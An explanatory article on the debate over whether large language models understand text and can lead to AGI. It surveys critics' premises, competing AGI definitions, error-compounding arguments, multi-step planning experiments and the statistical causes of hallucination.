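# Do large language models lack understanding, and are they a dead end for AGI?

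## What is the case against language models as a route to AGI?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Some researchers and company executives think LLMs are on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work, or have already reached it. Many others think LLMs do not understand text, cannot invent anything or learn from their mistakes, and will fall short of general intelligence however large they grow. Most of these objections are based on how the models work.

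### How a language model works

Text enters the model as tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large body of text through the network and, at every position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The error measure, called the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token:

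L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Suppose each word in "cats chase mice" is one token, and the model gives "cats" a probability of 0.01 as the opening word, "chase" 0.1 after "cats", and "mice" 0.5 after "cats chase". The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three errors are 4.61, 2.30 and 0.69. The loss is their average, 2.53. If the probability of "mice" rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 2.38. Training calculates which small change to each of the network's weights (the numbers inside it, often many billions) would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process over an enormous number of tokens. The network learns grammar and facts about cats to the extent that they help prediction, without anyone programming them in. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation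 to the distribution of language given its context, and contrasts this with a table of canned completions.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue text but is a poor assistant, so developers give it post-training. They first tune it on example instructions with good responses, then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Lin stresses that these stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so post-training is not a filter that can be removed. The claim that a current model "only learned to predict human text" therefore describes only the first part of its training.

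When a model is in use, software picks one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The model can therefore write out intermediate working, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. *Playing With AI* (2026), a study of LLMs on the 1977 text adventure Zork, cites a finding by Wei and colleagues that this improves arithmetic and commonsense reasoning. Everything the model uses at one time must fit in its context window.

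A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so a user's correction doesn't change them. The correction remains only in the text of that conversation, or in a notes file that the product saves and pastes into later prompts.

An agent is a model run in a loop by surrounding software, called a harness. The harness treats some of the model's outputs as commands, such as to run a search or a program, carries them out and adds the results to the context. The model then outputs the next command. The same pretrained model can be used in very different systems, so a claim that "LLMs cannot" do something is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies whether it concerns the network alone or the network with its tools, memory and loop.

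### The premises

Michael Stal, in *On the limits of large language models and the unattainability of AGI*, puts nearly the whole case into one article. Stal, a software architect at Siemens, argues that fixed weights cannot adapt to new concepts without retraining, that the next-token objective rewards correlation over causal understanding, and that the training data are a snapshot, whereas people explore, test hypotheses and revise. Greater scale, he says, adds quantity without closing that gap. Taken apart, the general case has five premises:

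1. LLMs do not understand the text they process.
2. Training by next-token prediction limits what they can come to do.
3. Because they learn from a fixed body of existing text, they can recombine it but produce nothing really new.
4. They cannot work by trial and revision: attempt something, detect the failure, and do better because of it.
5. AGI needs all of these abilities, and perhaps also a deeper theory of intelligence, or of physics, that nobody yet has.

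One of these objections can be wrong without the others being wrong. Critics mostly use the claim about next-token prediction to explain the other shortcomings, so someone could give it up and still point to poor performance. The claims about novelty and revision can be tested by experiment, so results from a new model can overturn a conclusion about either.

Whether models understand is harder to establish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models pass false-belief tests, which check whether a subject can track another person's mistaken belief, but often fail when the tests are changed slightly. The book treats as a separate question whether the underlying processes should be called "understanding".

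The argument needs the fifth premise to reach a conclusion about AGI. If general intelligence does not require understanding in the critic's sense, then proving that LLMs lack such understanding does not show that they can't lead to AGI. The premise follows from Stal's definition of AGI, which includes genuine understanding as opposed to pattern recognition, but an opponent who defines AGI differently has no reason to accept it.

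The best-known critics rely on different parts of the list:

- Emily Bender, a linguist, relies on the premise about understanding: a system that learns only from the form of language has no access to its meaning. She co-wrote the paper that coined "stochastic parrots", though Lin points out that the phrase belonged to a wider critique of scale, data provenance and social harm.
- Melanie Mitchell also starts from understanding, more cautiously. *Playing With AI* cites her warning against "wishful mnemonics", words like "thinks" that lead people to overestimate a system.
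- Gary Marcus combines the premises about understanding and novelty: with Ernest Davis he argues that statistical pattern recognition does not give the robust ability to combine known parts in new ways.
- François Chollet relies on the premise about novelty, since he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.
- Subbarao Kambhampati relies on the premise about trial and revision, and argues that LLMs can neither generate executable plans nor criticise their own, even with a chain of thought.
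- Richard Sutton relies on it too, in the form that a deployed LLM does not learn from the consequences of what it does.
- Yann LeCun joins the premise about token prediction to a claim about what AGI needs, namely a model of the physical world learned largely from sources other than text.

Prominent critics of LLMs disagree about what should replace them, so evidence that satisfies one may not persuade another. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) contrasts the views of Marcus and Davis with Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", which credits computation rather than hand-crafted assumptions with driving progress in AI. Supporters of scaling often quote that essay, though Sutton is himself a critic of LLMs.

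Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disputes the premise about token prediction. In an interview with George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he grants that LLMs train on one specific task but says the task is special because predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI was already here, since the LLMs of the time did things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that current models have reached a kind of AGI, since Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which reports her remark, cautions that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the models.

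### Three conclusions that critics run together

**LLMs alone will not suffice.** This claim is true if AGI requires even one ability that scaling cannot supply. It is now a modest claim, because developers already add tools, stored memory and reinforcement learning to their models.

**LLMs with additions will not be enough for AGI.** To support this claim, a critic has to show that the missing ability cannot come from a memory store, a search procedure, a logical solver, a robot body or further training. A critic who points out that weights stay fixed after training would also have to explain why nobody can build an LLM whose weights keep changing usefully.

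**LLM research leads away from AGI.** This claim could be true if LLMs take money and talent that would otherwise go to a better approach. But LLMs could also help people build the first AGI, even if it isn't a language model, in which case the claim could be false.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further than any of these and argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that general intelligence requires. That position is hard to reconcile with the complaint that LLMs misdirect research, because if no machine can achieve AGI, LLMs are not diverting researchers from an approach that would work.

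### How the definition of AGI changes the verdict

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit recent definition. Its thirty-odd authors include both Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses ten domains worth 10% each, adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test data.

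| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

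Both models are now old, and their totals reflect 2023 and 2025 rather than the present. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to stably acquire new information from recent experience, which a network with fixed weights does not do by itself. Under this definition, a system with full marks on everything else would score 90% and still not be AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights to favour breadth. It is also unclear whether to score the model alone or with a harness, since a model might pass some of the memory tests it otherwise fails if a harness saves its notes and feeds them back. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related gap in the definition, which does not state whether performance in response to prompts is meant to be enough.

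A second group of definitions is based on work. OpenAI's charter, for instance, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under such a definition, reliability and the ability to finish a job without supervision are central, and understanding is irrelevant. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out this criterion and say that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system can meet either kind of definition without meeting the other. One with no lasting memory might still do most paid work if the software around it kept good records, and one with an educated adult's full set of abilities might be too slow or too expensive to employ.

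Rating systems on a graded scale, instead of asking whether they are AGI, does not settle the dispute. Morris and colleagues rate systems by depth and breadth. *What General Intelligence Requires* reports that they rated frontier LLMs as "Emerging AGI" and that no deployed system had reached the next level, "Competent AGI", when they wrote. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that, under the same framework, current systems have not reached any level of genuine AGI.

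### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science. They use a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and conclude that current LLMs meet it.

Much of their argument is about what general intelligence does not require. As Erika Johnson of the University of California summarises it, general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like architecture or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these. They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, for which they can point to a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual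 humans. The second, expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third, superhuman tier is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They hold that frontier models meet the first two, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

They also briefly answer several of the premises above, and extracts appear in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They say that having a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances differed. They also say that intelligence doesn't require independent goals, since an oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. And they say that someone who masters chess slowly is as good a player as someone who masters it quickly.

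In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* later published, Vannacci (2026) objects that the comment compares people and LLMs by their outputs as if both were black boxes, when only people are. Engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, which is statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci argues that this principle already explains LLMs' behaviour, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence.

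This argument proves less than it seems to, because token prediction is only how the network was trained. It does not explain what the trained network computes when it answers a question about chemistry, just as natural selection explains why brains exist but not how a person does long division. Bergen himself says that the builders of these systems do not understand why they succeeded. Vannacci's test for machine intelligence requires behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for. No machine could pass this test, since a fully understood machine never does anything its mechanism does not account for.

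The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more careful version of the point in the comments at Daily Nous. He argued that output alone cannot be the criterion for intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could give all the right typed answers and have no intelligence. We infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, and how the behaviour came about is part of the evidence. The logic is sound, but it leaves the case of LLMs open, because an LLM cannot be such a table. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different twenty-token prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The network must be computing its answers somehow, and finding out what it computes requires investigation. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the whole dispute to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends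 on what a system does, and objects to the comment on that ground.

The longest reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is an extended version of a letter to *Nature* by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. They argue that the comment changes the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and a widely cited formal account by Legg and Hutter in 2007 describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. High scores on known tests do not establish that ability, partly because developers train towards the tests.

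Their best evidence is an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources. LLMs often reached the same final classifications as human evaluators, but they seemed to get there differently. When evidence was limited or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to classify confidently anyway. Their economic evidence, Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, is weaker for this purpose because it depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what the systems can do. Their statement that LLMs struggle with long chains of reasoning applies to particular models at a particular time and needs rechecking with each new generation.

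The underlying disagreement is about agency. An oracle that never acts can meet the standard set by Chen and his co-authors, but it has no goals to achieve across environments, so it fails the definition that Marcus and his co-authors prefer. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed a similar inconsistency in how the comment defines AGI by human tasks but then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans.

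More capable models have not ended the argument. Musser reports that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a field, has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. By the standard of the *Nature* comment, he comes close to conceding that Astra is AGI. Goertzel still doesn't call it AGI, because he finds no creative spark in it.

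### What AI researchers think

Critics of LLMs often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. According to its report, AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report and polled the society's community, receiving 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

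People usually infer more from that wording than it supports. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* presents the figure as doubt about systems that predict the next word, but the phrase does not mention language models or next-word prediction. "Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, and "scaling up" is only one of the things researchers might do with them. A respondent who expected AGI from an LLM with a new kind of memory could still have answered "very unlikely". The result therefore measures opinion on whether scale alone will suffice, not how many respondents think LLMs with additions will fail or that LLM research is a diversion.

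The 76% may well come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, a group that AAAI describes as self-selected.

The doubters may think that AGI also needs symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and logic as opposed to learned weights. In the reasoning section, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That supports combining the two approaches more than abandoning one. The survey also predates GPT-5 and everything since, and there seems to be no newer survey with the same question.

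## Does predicting one token at a time limit what a model can do?

Some critics who blame next-token prediction for the failings of LLMs mean the way developers train a model, while others mean the way it writes, one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that much of the debate confuses the two. A model that has learned a task well could still make mistakes as it writes, and software that checks its steps could correct them. But if the problem is in the training, the model may never have learned the task, and checking won't help. A simpler worry is that a system trained only to guess words can't learn to do anything else.

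### The objective and the mechanism

The simpler worry, like Vannacci's argument, confuses the training objective with the mechanism that training produces. If a corpus contains many lines of arithmetic such as "47 × 83 = 3,901", a network could lower its loss on them by memorising them or by developing some procedure for multiplication. The loss formula doesn't distinguish between the two, but only the procedure also works on problems that aren't in the corpus.

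Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued in 2023 that prediction pushes a network towards the deeper kind of mechanism. He gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective gathers everyone at the end and names the criminal. He argued that a model must have followed the plot to predict that name well. In the transcript of the conversation, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network that compresses text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it. A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he described accurate prediction as "the way you operationalize understanding".

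Sutskever's argument shows that next-word prediction doesn't set a low limit on what a model can learn. Some words depend on long chains of inference, so a model can keep lowering its loss by getting better at inference. But the argument doesn't show that training will find that improvement. A model can often guess the culprit without working through the clues, because its training data include reviews of the book or because the genre favours the least likely suspect. Working through them also reduces the loss very little. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, raising the probability of the right name from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the loss on that token by 2.2 but cuts the average loss over the book by only 0.00002. Small improvements on common phrases lower the average far more, at least until the network has few left to make. Sutskever therefore also has to assume that whatever helps a model predict the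 culprit's name helps it predict a great many other tokens. That's plausible, but it is a claim about how training turns out in practice.

Another objection is that a system that predicts what people write can at best match people. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel raised this with Sutskever, who rejected it, though he also thought the eventual form of AGI would probably not be this exact paradigm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the objection the same year because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone who writes down the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, can choose the primes first and then only has to multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes.

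Developers also usually add reinforcement learning, so imitation is no longer the whole objective. If a grader rewards programs that pass its tests, the model gains nothing by reproducing the mistakes a typical person would make. The model still outputs probabilities over tokens, but they no longer estimate what a human author would write next. But this training can only reinforce successes that the model sometimes produces and the grader can recognise, so a model that never solves a certain kind of problem gets no training signal from those problems.

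### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun's best-known argument is about writing. He presented it at a debate at New York University in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, cite. An autoregressive model is one that takes its own earlier outputs as input, as LLMs do. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step is e, so the chance of getting a step right is 1 − e. Two steps in a row succeed with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and n steps with probability:

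P(no mistake in n steps) = (1 − e)^n

The probability of success, (1 − e)^n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small e is. It falls to 50% at a length of n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e).

| Error rate per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of 1,000 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 693 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 90% |

Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula but draw a more optimistic conclusion. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times longer. They think this helps explain how the length of tasks that models can finish, as measured by the evaluation group METR, could grow exponentially while scores on short tests rose slowly.

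The formula describes a language model only if errors are independent, the risk is the same at every step, and no error is repaired. The assumption about repair matters most. If a model, or a program that checks its work, fixes 90% of its errors, an error rate of 0.01 per step drops to 0.001, and the chance of a correct answer falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69. It is also unclear what counts as an error. LeCun's version counts errors by token, but most tokens in an essay have several acceptable alternatives, and a clumsy word doesn't ruin what follows. Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal statement of the argument assumes that exactly one response is right.

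Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, drop the assumption of equal risk. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. On that basis they separate k "key" tokens, with a substantial error rate, from all the others, whose error rate falls towards zero as context builds up:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

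In a 1,000-token answer, a 1% risk of error at every token leaves almost no chance of a perfect result. If only 90 key tokens carry that risk, the chance is about 40%. But if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the chance still falls exponentially as the text gets longer, though more slowly. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, as it might if a long argument depended on a fixed number of decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that this happens. They call their model a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data.

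Sinha and colleagues tested this directly by giving each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns, so the models were getting less accurate as they went along.

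To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. The likely cause is that the models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a page full of wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums. The risk of error in these models therefore rose with earlier mistakes, whereas LeCun had assumed it was constant.

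The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may lead a model to favor success over a natural continuation. Removing the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation may also help, since they then reason anew at each turn. Telling an ordinary model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

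In a harder variant, models had to do all the additions within one turn. Large models that answered directly could do no more than six. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 did 2,176 at 80% accuracy or better, and Claude Sonnet 4 did 432. These are 2025 models and the task is artificial, so the exact figures are of little use for judging current systems on real work. But all of these models write one token at a time, so it is hard to blame the weaker models' failures on that.

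Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, tries to strengthen the pessimistic view with a theorem. A model's "decision advantage" is the probability that its internal state gives to the right conclusion minus the probability it gives to the opposite one. According to the theorem, this advantage decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning, so beyond some critical length the model can't reliably tell the right conclusion from the opposite one.

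The proof assumes that every step multiplies the difference between a right and a wrong line of reasoning by at most some fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a difference of 0.9 falls to 0.1 after about 219 steps. Exponential decay follows directly from this assumption, so the result's relevance to real models depends almost entirely on whether they satisfy it. Liao acknowledges that the paper does not derive the assumption. There is some reason to doubt it, because a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, can reread every earlier token exactly while that token stays in the context window, so a correct intermediate result in the text remains available. The theorem also excludes backtracking, branching and resets, and Liao concludes that, in practice, long reasoning has to proceed in shorter segments.

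### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had already tried the shortest possible segments, with a separate model call for every move of the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the bottom disk, the player must shift all the others to the spare peg, and then shift them all again to put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

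Apple researchers found in 2025 that models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle collapsed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the full solution in one go. A twenty-disk puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. If a model makes one error per thousand moves on average, and the errors are independent, its chance of a perfect run is about 1 in 10^456.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often. It repeated the call for each move until one answer led every other by three votes.

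Suppose a single call is right with probability p. In the worst case, all the wrong calls agree with one another. The right answer then wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability:

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is 99.9%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even a much longer task needs few extra votes per move. In the actual run, MAKER solved the twenty-disk puzzle without an error.

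That is a counterexample to the claim that anything built on next-token predictors must go wrong over a long enough task. It has no bearing on whether LLMs have insight, because the researchers put the winning strategy in every prompt and chose how to divide the task so that they could test execution separately. They also acknowledge that a person could write a program to solve the puzzle.

Voting works only if the model's mistakes are scattered. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces on a line by sliding and jumping them. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so n = 12 needs only 168. Most of those moves were easy for the models, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, and it tended to repeat the same mistake. Requiring more votes then makes the wrong answer more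 likely to win. By the formula above, if a model is right 40% of the time on a move, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it must lead by ten.

Their remedy is to look ahead when the votes for a move disagree. The system asks the model for the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and takes a vote among these sequences. A bad move often leads to a contradiction soon after, which gives the model a chance to revise it within the same reply. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles up to n = 13, compared with n = 11 when it handled each move in isolation. Different models got stuck on different moves, so a vote between models might also help. LeCun's argument still has some force, because long tasks require a way to detect errors, and asking a model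 repeatedly doesn't detect the errors it makes consistently.

### A shortcut learned in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main concern is a failure in training, which would leave a model with nothing for a checker to rescue. In pretraining, the model always predicts from the true text so far and never from its own output, a procedure called teacher forcing. In principle this loses nothing, because the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

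P(r₁, r₂, r₃) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ given r₁) × P(r₃ given r₁ and r₂)

A perfect next-token predictor could therefore produce any kind of text, including plans. Whether teacher forcing leads to such a predictor is another matter.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this with a simple path-finding task. Several separate paths lead out from a starting node. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Suppose the paths are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8, and the goal is 8. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8, and the only difficult part is the 5, because the two paths look alike from 7. An easy way to find it is to work backwards from 8 to 1 to 5.

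During training, however, the model predicts the 1 after it has received the correct 7 and 5, so it only has to find the link that begins with 5. The same trick gives it the 8. The paper calls this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the trick, it can learn to plan only from predicting the 5. A backwards search with one faulty step does no better than a guess, so partial progress doesn't reduce the training error. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one combination in 100,000 would produce any improvement.

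The models failed as this reasoning predicts. The researchers trained transformers, and also Mamba, a different type of network, on up to 200,000 examples until the models fit the examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models picked the first step at random, so with two paths they were right half the time. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, most of the models followed that path to its end almost every time. But when the researchers reversed the target, so that the model wrote the path from goal to start, even small models trained from scratch learned the task. The networks could represent the solution, but ordinary training in the forward direction didn't find it.

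Later work has found several ways around this. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at each position. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with half a million examples. On a logic task in which the model must choose values that make a formula true, training models to predict seven tokens at a time raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

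Huang and colleagues also built a graph that branches at every node, where the cheat can't work. Ordinary training began to succeed on this graph as the data grew, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so the cheat is only part of the explanation. Their analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer suggests that the extra target helps the first layer learn to find the goal, so the next layer can work backwards from it. All these models still generated one token at a time in use, and only their training had changed, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis.

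Multi-token prediction does not always work. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it failed on a larger graph of five paths, while training a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) finds that multi-token objectives made ordinary next-token prediction significantly worse in one comparison, and proposes that models predict their own next internal state. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps teacher forcing but inserts future subgoals into the training text. A model trained this way could generate its own subgoals and complete two-path graphs of length ten.

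It's uncertain how far the problem extends beyond such puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it harms story-writing, because a writer has to plan the backstory before the conflict it will later resolve, but they haven't tested this. Reinforcement learning avoids this particular problem, since the model continues from its own tokens and isn't given part of the answer.

### What one pass through the network can compute

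Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used the same kind of graph and found that next-token training doesn't fail completely. They asked only for the first node on the correct path, which removes the cheat, and measured how many steps ahead a model could look without writing out intermediate steps. A tiny transformer learned to look three steps ahead. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) reached seven from examples in its prompt with its reasoning switched off. These gains are small relative to the enormous increase in model size.

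The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models trained on five-step problems could then solve some eight-step ones, but models trained directly on eight-step problems never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on both easy and hard cases managed at least 15 steps. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward search as a chain of thought, the models solved 20-step graphs, the longest tested, after just 20 training updates.

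There are also mathematical limits on what a model can do before it writes anything. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under a realistic assumption about the precision of the network's arithmetic, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems if each component can test whether enough of its inputs are on. The class includes multiplication and the addition of long lists of numbers, but probably not tracking a long series of changes that each depend on the one before. For example, suppose someone lines up five cups and reads out a list of instructions for rearranging them. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can report the final order in one pass for lists of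 every length.

A chain of thought removes this limit, because each token the model writes becomes an input to the next pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the effect depends on how much the model writes. If the number of intermediate tokens grows only logarithmically with the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can handle tasks like the cups by writing down the new order after each instruction. If it grows polynomially, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which theorists usually treat as the standard for a tractable problem.

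These theorems concern what a slightly generalised transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, not what training will find, so they don't contradict the path-finding failure. They also don't explain every weakness of models that answer directly. Sinha and colleagues' models couldn't add more than six numbers without a chain of thought, but a transformer can do that kind of addition in a single pass, so the failure must have come from what the models had learned. Critics can fairly say that an LLM does limited work per token, but the same limit doesn't necessarily apply to an LLM that writes out its working.

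### Why some false statements follow from the statistics

Language models also state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some of this follows from pretraining even if the training data contain no errors, because a model's ability to recognise true statements limits how reliably it can produce them. Someone who used a model's probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones would misclassify some of them. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice that misclassification rate, minus some correction terms.

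A model can't recognize facts that follow no pattern and that it hasn't seen. For example, it can't work out someone's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published to estimate how many such facts a model will lack. In a random sample, the share of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new to the sample. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This prediction applies to a model that answers the questions and whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training data, which pretraining encourages.

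A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could make a language model more likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it, so developers who train for high scores encourage their models to guess.

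"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t, give one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 50% sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1), so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure would gain 0.6 on average, so it should answer. This scoring helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a model that abstains also gives up the answers it would have guessed correctly. If the fact is published somewhere, a search tool may let the model answer without guessing.

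## Can a system trained on text understand what it says?

Some critics think a model that never stated a falsehood could still understand nothing it wrote. Other researchers think today's models understand a great deal. They disagree partly about the word "understand", which has at least three meanings in this debate. Evidence that a model understands in one sense may be irrelevant to whether it understands in another.

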